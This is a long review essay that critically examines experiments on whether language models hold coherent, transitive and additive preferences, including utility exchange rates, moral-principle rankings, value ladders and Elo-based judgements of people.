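Mazeika and colleagues made the best-known case that models have coherent utilities. They used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For most experiments they asked each question ten times. More capable models had firmer preferences and fewer cycles, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models, the cycle rate was below 1 per cent. They concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

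Researchers gave models one outcome description at a time and recorded the numerical activity inside the network. They then looked for a weighted sum of these numbers, called a linear probe, that would predict the outcome's utility. In the larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted to the choices themselves. This is some of the best evidence for reliable single judgements, because the network had only one outcome to process and its activity could already be used to predict that outcome's utility. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it chooses. A probe might also separate asteroid strikes from free kayaks by detecting whether a text is about something pleasant.

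They also tested whether changing the prompt affected the utilities. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels "A" and "B", reworded the questions slightly, and put them after long passages of code. The utilities before and after each change correlated strongly.

These checks make it unlikely that the ranking depends on punctuation or on the letter in front of an option. But a correlation over such a varied list, like accuracy on held-out choices, depends mostly on the large differences between options, so it can be high even if the order of the kayak, the horse and the parrot changes each time. The rewordings were also mild, such as asking which choice the model "would select" instead of which it preferred. More substantial changes to the question had larger effects.

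### News or a decision?

Mazeika and colleagues didn't state in their prompt that the two outcomes were mutually exclusive. Critics argue that the prompt can therefore be read in two very different ways.

"A stranger is saved from a terminal illness" and "you receive $30" can be read as two pieces of news or as options to choose between. You might reasonably be happier to hear about the $30, because doctors save strangers every day and people rarely give you money. But if you are choosing which one happens, taking the $30 means letting the stranger die. In one critic's test, GPT-4o mini picked the money in most of its answers when the money was listed second. When he stated that the person would die if the model took the money, it picked saving the life more than 99.9 per cent of the time in both orders.

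The results of this test varied even when the prompt was identical. When the critic repeated it, GPT-4o mini favoured the money about 60 per cent of the time in some runs and the life about 90 per cent of the time in others. The original experiment's first author tried the same prompt and found that the model favoured the life more than 95 per cent of the time, and the two of them didn't settle why the results differed.

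The ambiguity matters most for what the experiment calls exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody asked the model to make that trade. They fitted utilities to choices between outcomes such as saving different numbers of people from different countries, and then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

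Here N is the number of people, a is how quickly utility rises with N, and b is the utility of one person. Two numbers of people are worth the same if their utilities are equal. If both countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. A modest shift in utility can therefore turn a mild preference into an alarming one. With a = 0.5, for example, a difference in b of 0.27 gives an exchange rate of about 1.7, and a difference of 0.91 gives about 6.2.

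The critic reran this experiment with the released code. With the original wording, he found a rate of about 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When he added to each option a statement that the people in the other option would die, the rate fell to about 1.7. The countries he reported stayed in the same order, with Nigeria first, Japan second and the United States third.

The first author replied that the prompt was meant to compare two pieces of news against an assumed background, not two exclusive choices. He said that spelling out the deaths describes different states of the world, so he wouldn't expect the same utilities. He accepted that the paper should have been clearer about this and that the models have no single utility function. He added that the exchange rates come much closer to 1 when a model reasons before answering. He still thinks the models have utilities in a meaningful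 sense, and that these utilities depend on how much a model reasons before it answers.

This reply protects the claim that the choices are coherent, but it weakens the claim about what the models value. As the critic pointed out, if you hear that an American has been saved from malaria, you also learn that an American had malaria, which is unusual and may point to an outbreak. The same news from Nigeria is less surprising, so it implies less bad news. Someone who values both lives equally could therefore prefer the Nigerian news. The utilities may fit the choices very well without measuring how much the model values a life.

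The critics also asked what it means when a model gives the same letter after the options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this expresses indifference, and they give an example. Asked to choose between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o answers "A" whichever option comes first. It chooses the money in both orders when the amount is $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount is $1,000. The order therefore seems to decide the answer only when the options are close in value.

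The example leaves a wide gap between $1,000 and $10,000. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car, because $3,100 is better than $3,000. If it kept answering "A" in both orders at $3,100, $3,500 and $4,000, it would have no precise ranking of money against cars, only a broad range in which it picks whichever option is listed first. Averaging the two orders would give a win rate of 0.5 in either case.

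### Which wrong is worse?

Wasson and colleagues asked models which of two vignettes was morally worse. Each vignette describes a violation of one of seven moral principles: care for people's bodies, care for their feelings, fairness, liberty, loyalty, respect for authority, and sanctity, which covers religious and cultural purity. The seven principles form 21 pairs, and one set of answers contains a model's choices for all 21 at one level of severity and in one presentation order. Wasson and colleagues kept these sets separate, where most researchers would have averaged them.

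They estimated win rates from the probabilities a model assigns to "1" and "2" just before it writes its answer, instead of repeating the question. This removes the random variation that comes from drawing one answer at a time. It also required turning off the models' reasoning, and they leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Coin tosses would do so in only about 1 set in 400. But the preferences were mostly weak. Only 8 sets followed a ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 fitted a ranking in 9 of its 12 sets, but none reached 0.9 on every pair.

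The test that 24 of 60 sets failed is stricter than the measure Mazeika and colleagues used, which gave a cycle rate below 1 per cent. Each set has seven principles, which form 35 triples, and a single cycle among them fails the whole set. If each failing set had exactly one cycle, the cycle rate would be 24 out of 2,100 triples, or 1.1 per cent. The true rate is higher if some sets had several. The moral test is also harder, because all the vignettes in a set are about equally severe, while the 500 outcomes in the other study included many pairs where one option was obviously better.

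Presentation order had a larger effect. Wasson and colleagues tested five models at six levels of severity, and in each of these 30 cases they compared the results before and after swapping the first and second vignette in every pair. The swap changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 cases. This count includes changes as small as two neighbouring wrongs trading places, but some changes were much larger. At the fourth level of severity, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and as the second least bad in the other. Its two rankings differed on which wrong was worse in 18 of the 21 pairs.

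Both of those rankings are transitive, so either would pass a transitivity test on its own. A simple position bias can have the same effect. If a researcher lists the seven principles alphabetically and always shows the earlier one first, a model that always answers "1" will rank them in alphabetical order. If the researcher swaps the vignettes, the model will produce the reverse ranking. This bias can be discovered only by analysing the two orders separately, but a ranking found in one order may not be a ranking of the wrongs themselves.

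### How averaging can create a ranking

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a single transitive ranking. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. But no averaged ranking matched any ranking in the separate sets.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model compares an injury, a betrayal and an insult in two sets, and these are the probabilities of its answers:

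| Judgement | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The injury is worse than the betrayal | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| The betrayal is worse than the insult | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| The injury is worse than the insult | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In set 1 the model usually judges the injury worse than the betrayal, the betrayal worse than the insult, and the insult worse than the injury, which forms a cycle. In set 2 all three preferences are reversed, so the cycle runs in the other direction. In the averages the injury is worst, followed by the betrayal and then the insult. This ranking is consistent, but the model didn't follow it in either set.

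The averages also pass the separate test that allows a model to switch between rankings from one choice to the next. Any ranking that puts the injury above the betrayal and the betrayal above the insult must also put the injury above the insult. The probability of putting the injury above the insult therefore can't be lower than the sum of the other two probabilities minus 1. In set 1 it should be at least 0.8 but is only 0.4. Set 2 breaks the same rule when we read its preferences in the opposite direction. For the averages, the probability has to be at least 0.3, and it is 0.65.

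Averaging generally makes this test easier to pass, because it pulls probabilities towards the middle when the sets disagree. With three outcomes, choice probabilities that all lie between one third and two thirds always pass. This may explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash passed only on the average of its sets.

The models seem to share a rough tendency to treat physical harm as worse than disloyalty, as most people did in an earlier study. Physical harm was first or second in 28 of the 36 separate rankings, and disrespect for authority and disloyalty took the last two places in 20 of them. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an illusion, which is too strong if they mean that it reflects no pattern in the separate rankings. Each level of severity used different vignettes, so a model could reasonably rank the principles differently from one level to the next. With 5,040 possible rankings,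 an average will also often match none of the separate rankings exactly.

Even this tendency may not reflect how the models rank the principles. Human raters had judged the vignettes about physical harm to be more severe than those about disloyalty at every level, so the models may have been picking the more serious act. Either way, the averaged ranking describes a model's overall tendency across 252 questions. Someone relying on Grok's answer to just one of them could have got the opposite answer by reversing the order of the two vignettes.

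## Do judgements stay consistent when one consequence is made better or worse?

Ajayi and colleagues use value ladders to test how a model's choices change as one outcome gets better. When models saw two versions of an outcome together, they nearly always preferred the better one. But when they compared each version with an unrelated outcome, about two fifths of the resulting curves fell at some point, meaning that an improvement made the model less likely to pick the outcome. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models have significantly incoherent values. The evidence is good for some models, but the two main figures exaggerate the contrast.

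### Building and checking the ladders

Ajayi and colleagues kept the outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues that had a property that could be better or worse. They left out sums of money, which differ only in amount. They also left out policies that either happen or don't, such as abolishing the Electoral College, and changes with no agreed better direction, such as a rise in the number of Hindus. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 chose a property and wrote a ladder of three worse and three better versions. People then read all the ladders and found 35 that needed revision.

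One ladder varies how happy a person is for ten minutes. Ajayi and colleagues give its rungs in full, and in shortened form they are:

| Rung | What the person feels |
|---|---|
| 1 | A faint flicker of contentment, too weak to call happiness |
| 2 | Slight pleasantness, below their usual good moods |
| 3 | Mild happiness |
| 4 | Happiness (the original outcome) |
| 5 | Strong happiness, clearly above an ordinary good mood |
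| 6 | Happiness that equals the best moments of their life |
| 7 | Happiness beyond anything they have felt before, with laughter, tears or a smile they can't hold back |

GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders in three ways. First, it chose between every pair of rungs, in both orders, and 123 ladders passed because it picked the intended rung at least 95 per cent of the time. It also sorted the seven rungs from a shuffled list, and got the order exactly right for 109 ladders. Finally, it judged each step between neighbouring rungs ten times, to check whether only the intended property changed. One hundred ladders passed all three checks.

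The check on single steps was lenient. Under the statistical threshold Ajayi and colleagues used, a step counted as seriously flawed only if all ten verdicts went against it, and a ladder failed only if four of its six steps were seriously flawed. Of the 146 ladders, 9 passed outright, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ladders, which therefore make up at least 91 of the final 100.

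A step on the happiness ladder can change more than how happy the person is. Rung 7 adds laughter and tears. Rung 4 is the bare sentence "A human is happy for ten minutes", while Opus wrote longer and more vivid descriptions for the other rungs. A model that reacts to length or vividness could change its choice at rung 4 because of the wording, not the person's happiness.

A further problem is that the auditor is itself a model. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares having one model judge another's moral sensitivity to letting students mark each other's homework, because nobody has established that the judge is competent. This matters little for happiness, where any reader can see that the order is right, but more for the 29 ladders about American politics, where people disagree about what counts as an improvement.

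### Two rungs together, or one rung and a rival

Ajayi and colleagues compared every rung with the 30 rivals, 20 times each, which took about 420,000 questions per model. They tested 16 configurations, counting a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two. With reasoning on, the model writes out its thinking before it answers.

In the table, "direct choices" are choices between two rungs of the same ladder. Each ladder has 42 of these, because each of its 21 pairs appears in both orders. The last two columns describe the curves of win rates against the rivals.

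| Model | Reasoning | Direct choices right | Ladders with all 42 right (of 100) | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 98.2% | 72 | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 98.8% | 74 | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | on | 97.5% | 49 | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | off | 98.6% | 63 | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | on | 94.2% | 20 | 74.0% | 74.3% |
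| Nemotron 3 Super | off | 97.7% | 47 | 71.9% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 99.4% | 85 | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 99.0% | 70 | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 99.2% | 79 | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 98.4% | 56 | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 98.5% | 64 | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 95.8% | 24 | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| Mistral Small | on | 98.9% | 68 | 59.8% | 84.0% |
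| Llama 3.1 8B | off | 95.9% | 34 | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| Ministral 3B | off | 90.8% | 12 | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | off | not measured | not measured | 10.1% | 87.4% |

On average, the models got 97.3 per cent of the direct choices right, but only 59.5 per cent of their curves never fell. Most curves were still close to a steady rise or decline, with an average isotonic R² of 0.932, and 77.2 per cent of curves had a significant upward trend.

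The gap between 97.3 and 59.5 is misleading, because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole curves. A curve has six steps and fails if any of them is a fall. If each step had a 92 per cent chance of not falling, independently of the others, only about 61 per cent of curves would pass.

A fairer comparison uses the share of ladders on which a model got every direct choice right. Across the 15 configurations with both measurements, this share averages 54.5 per cent, while 62.8 per cent of their curves never fell. By this measure, the models did slightly better when comparing rungs with rivals than when choosing between two rungs of the same ladder. The comparison is still imperfect, because a curve that stays level counts as never falling, whereas a direct choice is right only if the model picks the better rung.

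The contrast still holds for GPT-5.4. With reasoning on, it got all 42 direct choices right on 85 ladders, but only 58.6 per cent of its curves never fell. With reasoning off, the figures were 70 ladders and 41.3 per cent. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a model can recognise an improvement and still fail to account for it in other comparisons. Nemotron 3 Super with reasoning on shows the opposite pattern, with 20 ladders and 74.0 per cent.

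Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that two rungs could also be so alike that a fall between them means nothing. The direct choices suggest that this isn't the main explanation. Even if every mistake had been between neighbouring rungs, the models would have put neighbours in the right order about 91 per cent of the time. But the models did so well partly because the audit had already removed the ladders that GPT-5.5 had trouble ordering.

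In one example from Ajayi and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Hybrid chose between a person's happiness, at different rungs of the happiness ladder, and saving one alligator from death. It picked the person's happiness less often at rung 4 than at rung 3, and less often at rung 7 than at rung 6. Rungs 4 and 7 are the two whose wording stands out. This may be a coincidence, but the drops could come from the wording rather than from how the model compares happiness with an alligator's life.

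### Level curves

Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest share of curves that never fall and the lowest share with a significant upward trend. At least 22 per cent of its curves never fall but show no significant upward trend. This may be because it often gives the same answer on all seven rungs, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curve as notably flat.

A level curve can be sensible. Ten minutes of happiness, however intense, shouldn't be chosen over the rescue of a thousand people. But such a curve doesn't show whether the model tracks how happy the person is. At the other extreme, 86.1 per cent of the curves for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had a significant upward trend, but only 25.3 per cent never fell. A model whose choices respond to the improvements has more chances to fail a test of strict monotonicity, so the test can favour a model that ignores them.

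### When a fall is a cycle

A fall in a win rate creates a preference cycle only if the rate drops from above 50 per cent to below it, but Ajayi and colleagues treat every fall as a cycle.

A model that picks rung 3 over the rival 90 per cent of the time and rung 4 over it only 80 per cent of the time still prefers both rungs to the rival, so there is no cycle. There would be a cycle if the win rates were 60 and 40 per cent, because the model would then prefer the rival to rung 4.

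The fall from 90 to 80 per cent breaks the stricter rule of strong stochastic transitivity, but a shopping agent with these win rates would still usually buy the right product. An agent with cyclic preferences could pay for a series of trades and end up with the product it started with.

Ajayi and colleagues define a measure that could separate many of the cycles from the smaller falls. It counts the curves that switch more than once between a clear win and a clear loss against the rival, since any such curve must drop from a clear win to a clear loss somewhere. They don't report the results, so we know from the experiment that about 40 per cent of curves fall somewhere, but not how many of those contain a cycle.

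Language models also violate strong stochastic transitivity in judgements that don't involve values. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on four kinds of comparison. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than random variation around a single ranking would explain. In one task, models judged which of two American cities has more people. A useful control would be a ladder of seven cities of increasing size, compared with 30 other cities. If models failed on it about as often as they fail on happiness, the problem would lie in how they make comparisons rather than in their values.

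### Random falls and temperature 0

Some curves would fall at some step by chance, even if every improvement made the model more likely to choose the outcome. Suppose the true chances of picking the seven rungs are 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent, and the model gives 20 independent answers on each rung. About one time in five, the rung with the 75 per cent chance will get fewer picks than the rung with the 65 per cent chance. The other five steps will each reverse about 7 to 13 per cent of the time. This hypothetical model would therefore score only about 40 per cent on strict monotonicity, well below the real models' average, even though its preferences rise at every step.

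This calculation doesn't apply directly to the experiment, because the models ran at temperature 0 and so gave nearly the same answer each time a question was repeated. Buchanan and Foster (2026) explain in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that at temperature 1, a model is slightly more likely to give an answer it scores slightly higher. Close to 0, it always gives the higher-scoring answer, so its choices show which answer scores higher but not by how much.

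The 20 answers on a rung are therefore mostly one answer per order, repeated ten times, so most win rates should be close to 0, 0.5 or 1. Most falls must then be repeatable, and random variation in the sampled answers can't explain many of them.

But temperature 0 can also turn a tiny difference into a large fall in the win rate. Suppose that, when the rung comes first, a model at temperature 1 would pick rung 4 over a rival 51 per cent of the time and rung 5 over the same rival 49 per cent of the time. At temperature 0, it picks rung 4 in all ten trials with that order and rung 5 in none. If its answers are the same for both rungs when the rival comes first, the win rate falls by 0.5 from rung 4 to rung 5. A slight difference in wording could cause this fall, and more repeats wouldn't reveal that because every repeat uses the same words.

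Ajayi and colleagues would need to reword a rung without improving it and measure how much the win rate changes. If such rewordings lowered the win rate as often as steps up the ladder do, the falls would be evidence that models are sensitive to wording, which other experiments have already shown. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* similarly checks whether a model identifies the same moral considerations after changes that shouldn't matter.

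The temperature also affects how an indifferent model scores. If it answers at random on every rung, its curve will fall somewhere, and so fail the test, more than 99% of the time, whereas the model that always answers "A" never fails.

### Reasoning and size

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fall most in OpenAI's models, by 32.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano, 20.2 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 17.3 for the full GPT-5.4. The gains were much smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 (4.1 points) and Nemotron 3 Super (2.1), and the share for GLM-4.5-Hybrid fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

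Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with an upward trend in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of the improvement may come from flatter curves. But reasoning doesn't seem to have made the models ignore the ladders. The true order of the rungs predicted the models' choices better than a shuffled order did, and for Nano and the full GPT-5.4 this advantage was slightly larger with reasoning than without. For Mini, it was about the same.

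Token limits also differed between developers. Ajayi and colleagues limited the GPT-5.4 models to 150 or 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) when reasoning was on, but allowed the other reasoning models 3,000. If the limit included hidden reasoning, GPT-5.4 may have run out of tokens before answering the harder questions. Ajayi and colleagues dropped replies without a readable answer, so the limit could have changed which questions counted.

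Ajayi and colleagues' results on size conflict with the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that larger, more capable models are more coherent. Without reasoning, 25.3 per cent of Nano's curves never fell, compared with 54.1 per cent for Mini and 41.3 per cent for the full GPT-5.4. With reasoning on, Mini also scored higher than the full model. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, scored about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent.

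This is weak evidence about the effect of size because it relies heavily on three models from one family, whose training may differ in other ways too. The larger models did recognise improvements more reliably, with direct accuracy without reasoning rising from 95.8 per cent for Nano to 98.4 for Mini and 99.0 for the full model. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have fewer cycles among unrelated outcomes, but this need not mean they have fewer falls on ladders.

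Ajayi and colleagues also credit post-training, because GLM-4.5 Base scored 10.1 per cent and GLM-4.5-Hybrid scored 79.5 per cent. But the two figures aren't comparable, because the base model was measured differently, from its answer probabilities. Nobody appears to have published a reply to the experiment or rerun it on newer models, so it's unclear whether the pattern has changed since GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

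### Differences between topics

When models did not use reasoning, 68 per cent of the curves about life and species never fell, compared with 40 per cent for religion and 38 per cent for personal freedom. For the models with reasoning on, the figures were 89, 43 and 39 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about religion and freedom, and that models reproduce these disagreements from their training texts. They add that ordinary noise would have affected all topics equally.

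The explanation is plausible, but the comparison uses eight ladders: four about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion. A single badly written step could explain the whole result on religion. For GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the score on religion from 7 to 10 per cent, or from two curves out of 30 to three. Noise could also affect topics unequally, because a topic with many close comparisons will have more falls than one where the same option nearly always wins.

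### Improvements in numbers

Models have less trouble when the improvement is stated as a number. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. When one portfolio had a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation, all twelve models favoured it every time, after correcting for position bias. The twelve included Llama 3.1 8B, so a model doesn't need to be especially capable to do this.

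That result corresponds to a direct choice between two rungs. Buchanan and Foster also ran a test closer to a comparison with a rival, in which they gradually improved a portfolio and compared each version with a fixed one. Every model switched from rejecting the portfolio to preferring it at some point, but the test didn't check whether a model's preference for the portfolio ever fell as it improved.

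The strength of the models' preferences was much less stable. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two changed every model's odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Buchanan and Foster conclude that models keep a fairly stable order of preference while the strength of each preference varies, and that this variation affects their choices only when two options are nearly equal. The falls on value ladders could have the same cause. But the ladders may also be harder to judge, because any two portfolios can be compared on the same two numbers, while ten minutes of happiness and an alligator's life have no common measure.

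Each value ladder changes one property of one outcome, and each rival is also a single outcome, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how a model would value an action with two outcomes, such as making a person happy and saving an alligator.

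## How do models judge several things taken together?

Few experiments ask models to value several things at once. In the most thorough one, Zhang and colleagues asked ten models to judge people rather than actions. The models had to say which of two people was morally better when each had done two things. Their answers mostly followed the sum of their ratings of the separate acts, except that a very good act counted for more in a pair than its own rating predicted. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models don't simply add the values of the acts, but this result may partly come from how the researchers measured those values.

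### Rating single acts and pairs of acts

Zhang and colleagues collected 229 short descriptions of acts, such as giving a homeless person a spare sandwich. Most came from earlier psychology studies, and the researchers added 80 that were very good or very bad. Each act falls under one of five moral principles: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. A language model labelled the acts from −2 for an extreme wrong to +2 for an extreme virtue. Three people also labelled them independently, and the median of their labels matched the model's label on 207 of the 229 acts. The researchers did not show the labels to the ten models they tested.

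The models first compared people who had each done one thing. Zhang and colleagues turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Every act starts with 1000 points and gains or loses points with each comparison. If acts i and j have ratings R(i) and R(j), the expected chance that i wins is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i)) / 400))

The winner gains 32 points multiplied by its chance of losing under the formula. If both acts have 1000 points, the winner gains 16. An act with 900 points has a 64 per cent chance of losing to one with 1000, so it would gain about 20 points by winning.

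Next, Zhang and colleagues picked 20 acts, one for each principle at each of the four levels other than neutral. They paired every two acts from different principles, which gave 160 profiles, each describing a person by two acts. For example, one person pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning car but also had drinks with a colleague during working hours behind the boss's back. Each model made 1,200 comparisons between profiles, with each profile appearing in 15 of them. The models made 29,134 choices in all, including 17,134 between single acts.

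### How well does the sum predict?

For each model, Zhang and colleagues fitted a straight line:

profile rating = β × (sum of the two act ratings) + α + ε

Here β is the slope, α is a constant, and ε is the part of a profile's rating that the line does not predict. On average, the line accounts for 73 per cent of the variance in profile ratings, ranging from 56 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80 per cent for Qwen3.5-Flash.

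This is weaker evidence for addition than it seems, because any rule that takes both acts into account will follow the sum fairly closely. For example, a judge who gave the better act double weight would still rank two heroic deeds above two crimes.

The slope averages 0.862, so when the summed act ratings of two profiles differ by 100 points, the ratings of the profiles themselves differ by about 86. To find out whether the method lowers the slope, Zhang and colleagues ran it on a simulated judge that adds perfectly. The judge took a model's act ratings as the true values, summed them for each profile, and always picked the profile with the higher total. Over ten runs for each model, the method gave an average slope of 0.973 instead of the true value of 1. They added the difference of 0.027 to the observed slope, which raised the average to 0.889. All ten corrected slopes are still below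 1.

A slope below 1 doesn't change which profile ranks higher, because multiplying every sum by 0.889 keeps them in the same order. The slope could also be below 1 only because the models were less predictable when they compared profiles, since occasional wins by the weaker profile pull ratings closer together. Zhang and colleagues accept that the corrected slopes describe the rating scales, not how much weight a model gives to each act.

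Some of the remaining 27 per cent of the variance must be noise, because 15 comparisons give only a rough rating. But the models also tended to depart from the line on the same profiles, with an average correlation of 0.565 between pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a shared way of combining acts. Part of the correlation may instead come from the test design, because all ten models judged the same pairs of profiles in the same order. A profile that happened to be compared with strong profiles early on would get a distorted rating from every model, even if all ten simply added up the acts.

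### Extra weight for extreme acts

A sharper test compares two groups of people whose acts differ but whose act ratings have nearly the same sum. Each person in the first group has an extreme virtue and a minor wrong, and each person in the second has two minor virtues. The summed ratings average 2119.0 and 2120.1, so a model that added the ratings would judge the groups about equally. Instead, the first group averages 1098.4 points and the second 1063.4. Zhang and colleagues call this difference of 35.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 24.5 to 43.0) an extremity premium. All ten models show it, and so does the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

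Under the Elo formula, a 35-point lead gives a 55 per cent chance of winning. A profile would gain about 35 points by winning one or two more of its 15 comparisons, so the effect will change the result only when two profiles are already close.

Human annotators disagreed with the labels of two of the 20 acts. Judging by how the groups change under the human labels, one of the two appears to be an act labeled a minor wrong that the annotators considered a minor virtue. These disagreements didn't create the premium, because leaving out every profile with either act raised it to 40.6 points.

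A more serious limitation is that the comparison uses 30 profiles built from only 15 acts. Each extreme virtue appears in four of the 20 profiles in its group. One of these acts is issuing thousands of protective documents to persecuted people and stopping deportation transports. If the single-act comparisons underrate it, the four profiles that contain it will do better than their sums predict, probably in every model. The confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it treats the acts as fixed and covers only noise in the models' choices. Because all ten models judged the same acts, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten experiments with different acts would be.

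### Could the models be adding after all?

Elo ratings are a more reliable guide to which acts a model values more than to how much more it values them. If a model always picks the act it values more, an act's rating depends on which other acts it beats, and a narrow win counts the same as an enormous one. Suppose a model gives four acts the values in the middle column below and adds them without error, but the comparisons produce only the evenly spaced ratings in the right column.

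| Act | Value to the model | Measured rating |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme virtue | 4 | 3 |
| Minor virtue | 1 | 1 |
| Minor wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Extreme wrong | −5 | −3 |

The model values an extreme virtue with a minor wrong at 3 and two minor virtues at 2, so it prefers the first pair. The measured ratings, however, add up to 2 for both pairs. A researcher who saw the ratings but not the underlying values would conclude that the model gives extreme acts extra weight, when it is only adding the values of the two acts.

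Two minor wrongs (−2) rank above an extreme wrong with a minor virtue (−4) on the same values, although the ratings again make the pairs equal. Zhang and colleagues also found this order, but the sums of the two groups were less closely matched in their study.

Their checks don't exclude this explanation. The simulated judge used the measured ratings as its true values, so the simulation could not show whether those ratings were squeezed at the extremes. In another check, they allowed the fitted line to curve, and the premium hardly changed, at 35.4 points. But the curve applies to the sum of two ratings, while the squeezing would affect each act's rating separately. They also dropped acts that had won or lost every comparison, because such acts may be more extreme than their ratings, and the premium rose to 42.6 points. But an act that lost one of its 15 comparisons could still have too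 moderate a rating.

Someone who adds up a model's ratings of single acts to predict how it will judge a person will sometimes be wrong. This practical warning from the experiment holds even though the fault may lie in the ratings rather than in how the model combines acts.

### When is adding justified?

Adding values assumes that whatever two options have in common makes no difference to which is better, which economists call separability. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025), a game theory paper, derives what this implies for outcomes that occur side by side. Suppose someone who prefers outcome A to outcome B would also prefer A with C to B with C, whatever C is. Then we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the number for a combination is the sum of the numbers for its parts. Only the unit of these numbers is arbitrary, so they have a natural zero, which utilities fitted to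 choices between single outcomes lack.

Preferences about shoes can violate separability, because someone may prefer a hat to a left shoe but prefer the left shoe to the hat if she already has the matching right shoe.

Separability also matters for methods that give every item one score, as Elo and Thurstonian models do. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) considers choosers with several priorities, which may depend on how items go together. It proves that one score per item can represent such a chooser only when the priorities are perfectly separable and the chooser is never indifferent or torn between them.

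When outcomes are uncertain, adding their values also assumes that it doesn't matter which outcomes occur together. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) notes that the expected value of an additive utility depends only on the separate chance of each outcome. Suppose one coin toss gives you both shoes or neither, while another gives you either the left shoe or the right. You have a 50 per cent chance of each shoe in both cases, so someone who adds the shoes' separate values will rate the tosses equally, even though only the first can give you a pair.

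In many situations, a sensible chooser shouldn't just add up values, and she can still be coherent when she doesn't. Suppose a judge scores each person by adding up the values of their acts, then adding half the value of the most extreme act. If Anna's acts are worth +8 and −2 and Ben's are worth +4 and +3, Anna scores 6 + 4 = 10 and Ben scores 7 + 2 = 9. Because each person gets exactly one score, the judge can rank any number of people without a cycle. Improving an act never lowers a score, so the rule also satisfies monotonicity.

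The rule breaks separability. If Anna and Ben each commit the same further wrong, worth −10, Anna scores −4 − 5 = −9 and Ben scores −3 − 5 = −8. Ben now ranks above Anna, although the new act is the same for both. Whether this is a fault depends on the subject. A grave wrong might reasonably change how we see everything else a person has done. It is harder to see why two plans for a high street should swap ranks because both will also raise the same tax.

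This suggests a way to test models without relying on ratings. Researchers could have a model choose between two people's profiles, then add the same act to both and check whether its choice changes. Frequent and repeatable reversals would show that the model's judgements aren't additive, whatever values are assigned to the acts.

Showing that a model is inconsistent requires separate evidence. For example, Ford and colleagues asked for a price in two ways and found disagreements between the answers, which a non-additive rule for combining an item's features can't explain.

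### How people combine good and bad deeds

Psychologists have long debated whether people add or average when they form an impression of someone. Suppose you know that a woman saved a child from drowning, and you then learn that she also returned a lost umbrella. Adding would raise your opinion of her a little, while averaging would lower it, because returning an umbrella is a much smaller deed than the rescue.

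Zhang and colleagues point out that their experiment can't distinguish adding from averaging. Every profile has two acts, so the average is always half the sum and gives the same ranking. Comparing profiles with different numbers of acts could separate the two rules. The difference would matter for judging consequences, because a model that averages could prefer an action less after a small benefit is added to it.

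Studies of people don't all support one rule for judging several things together. In 1972, Michael Birnbaum found that when people judge someone who has done two wrongs, they give the worse one more weight than a plain average would. Other research found that a larger good act makes up for little more than a smaller one does, and that people give extra weight to negative or extreme behaviour. A 2024 study found that averaging describes well how people judge character from several traits.

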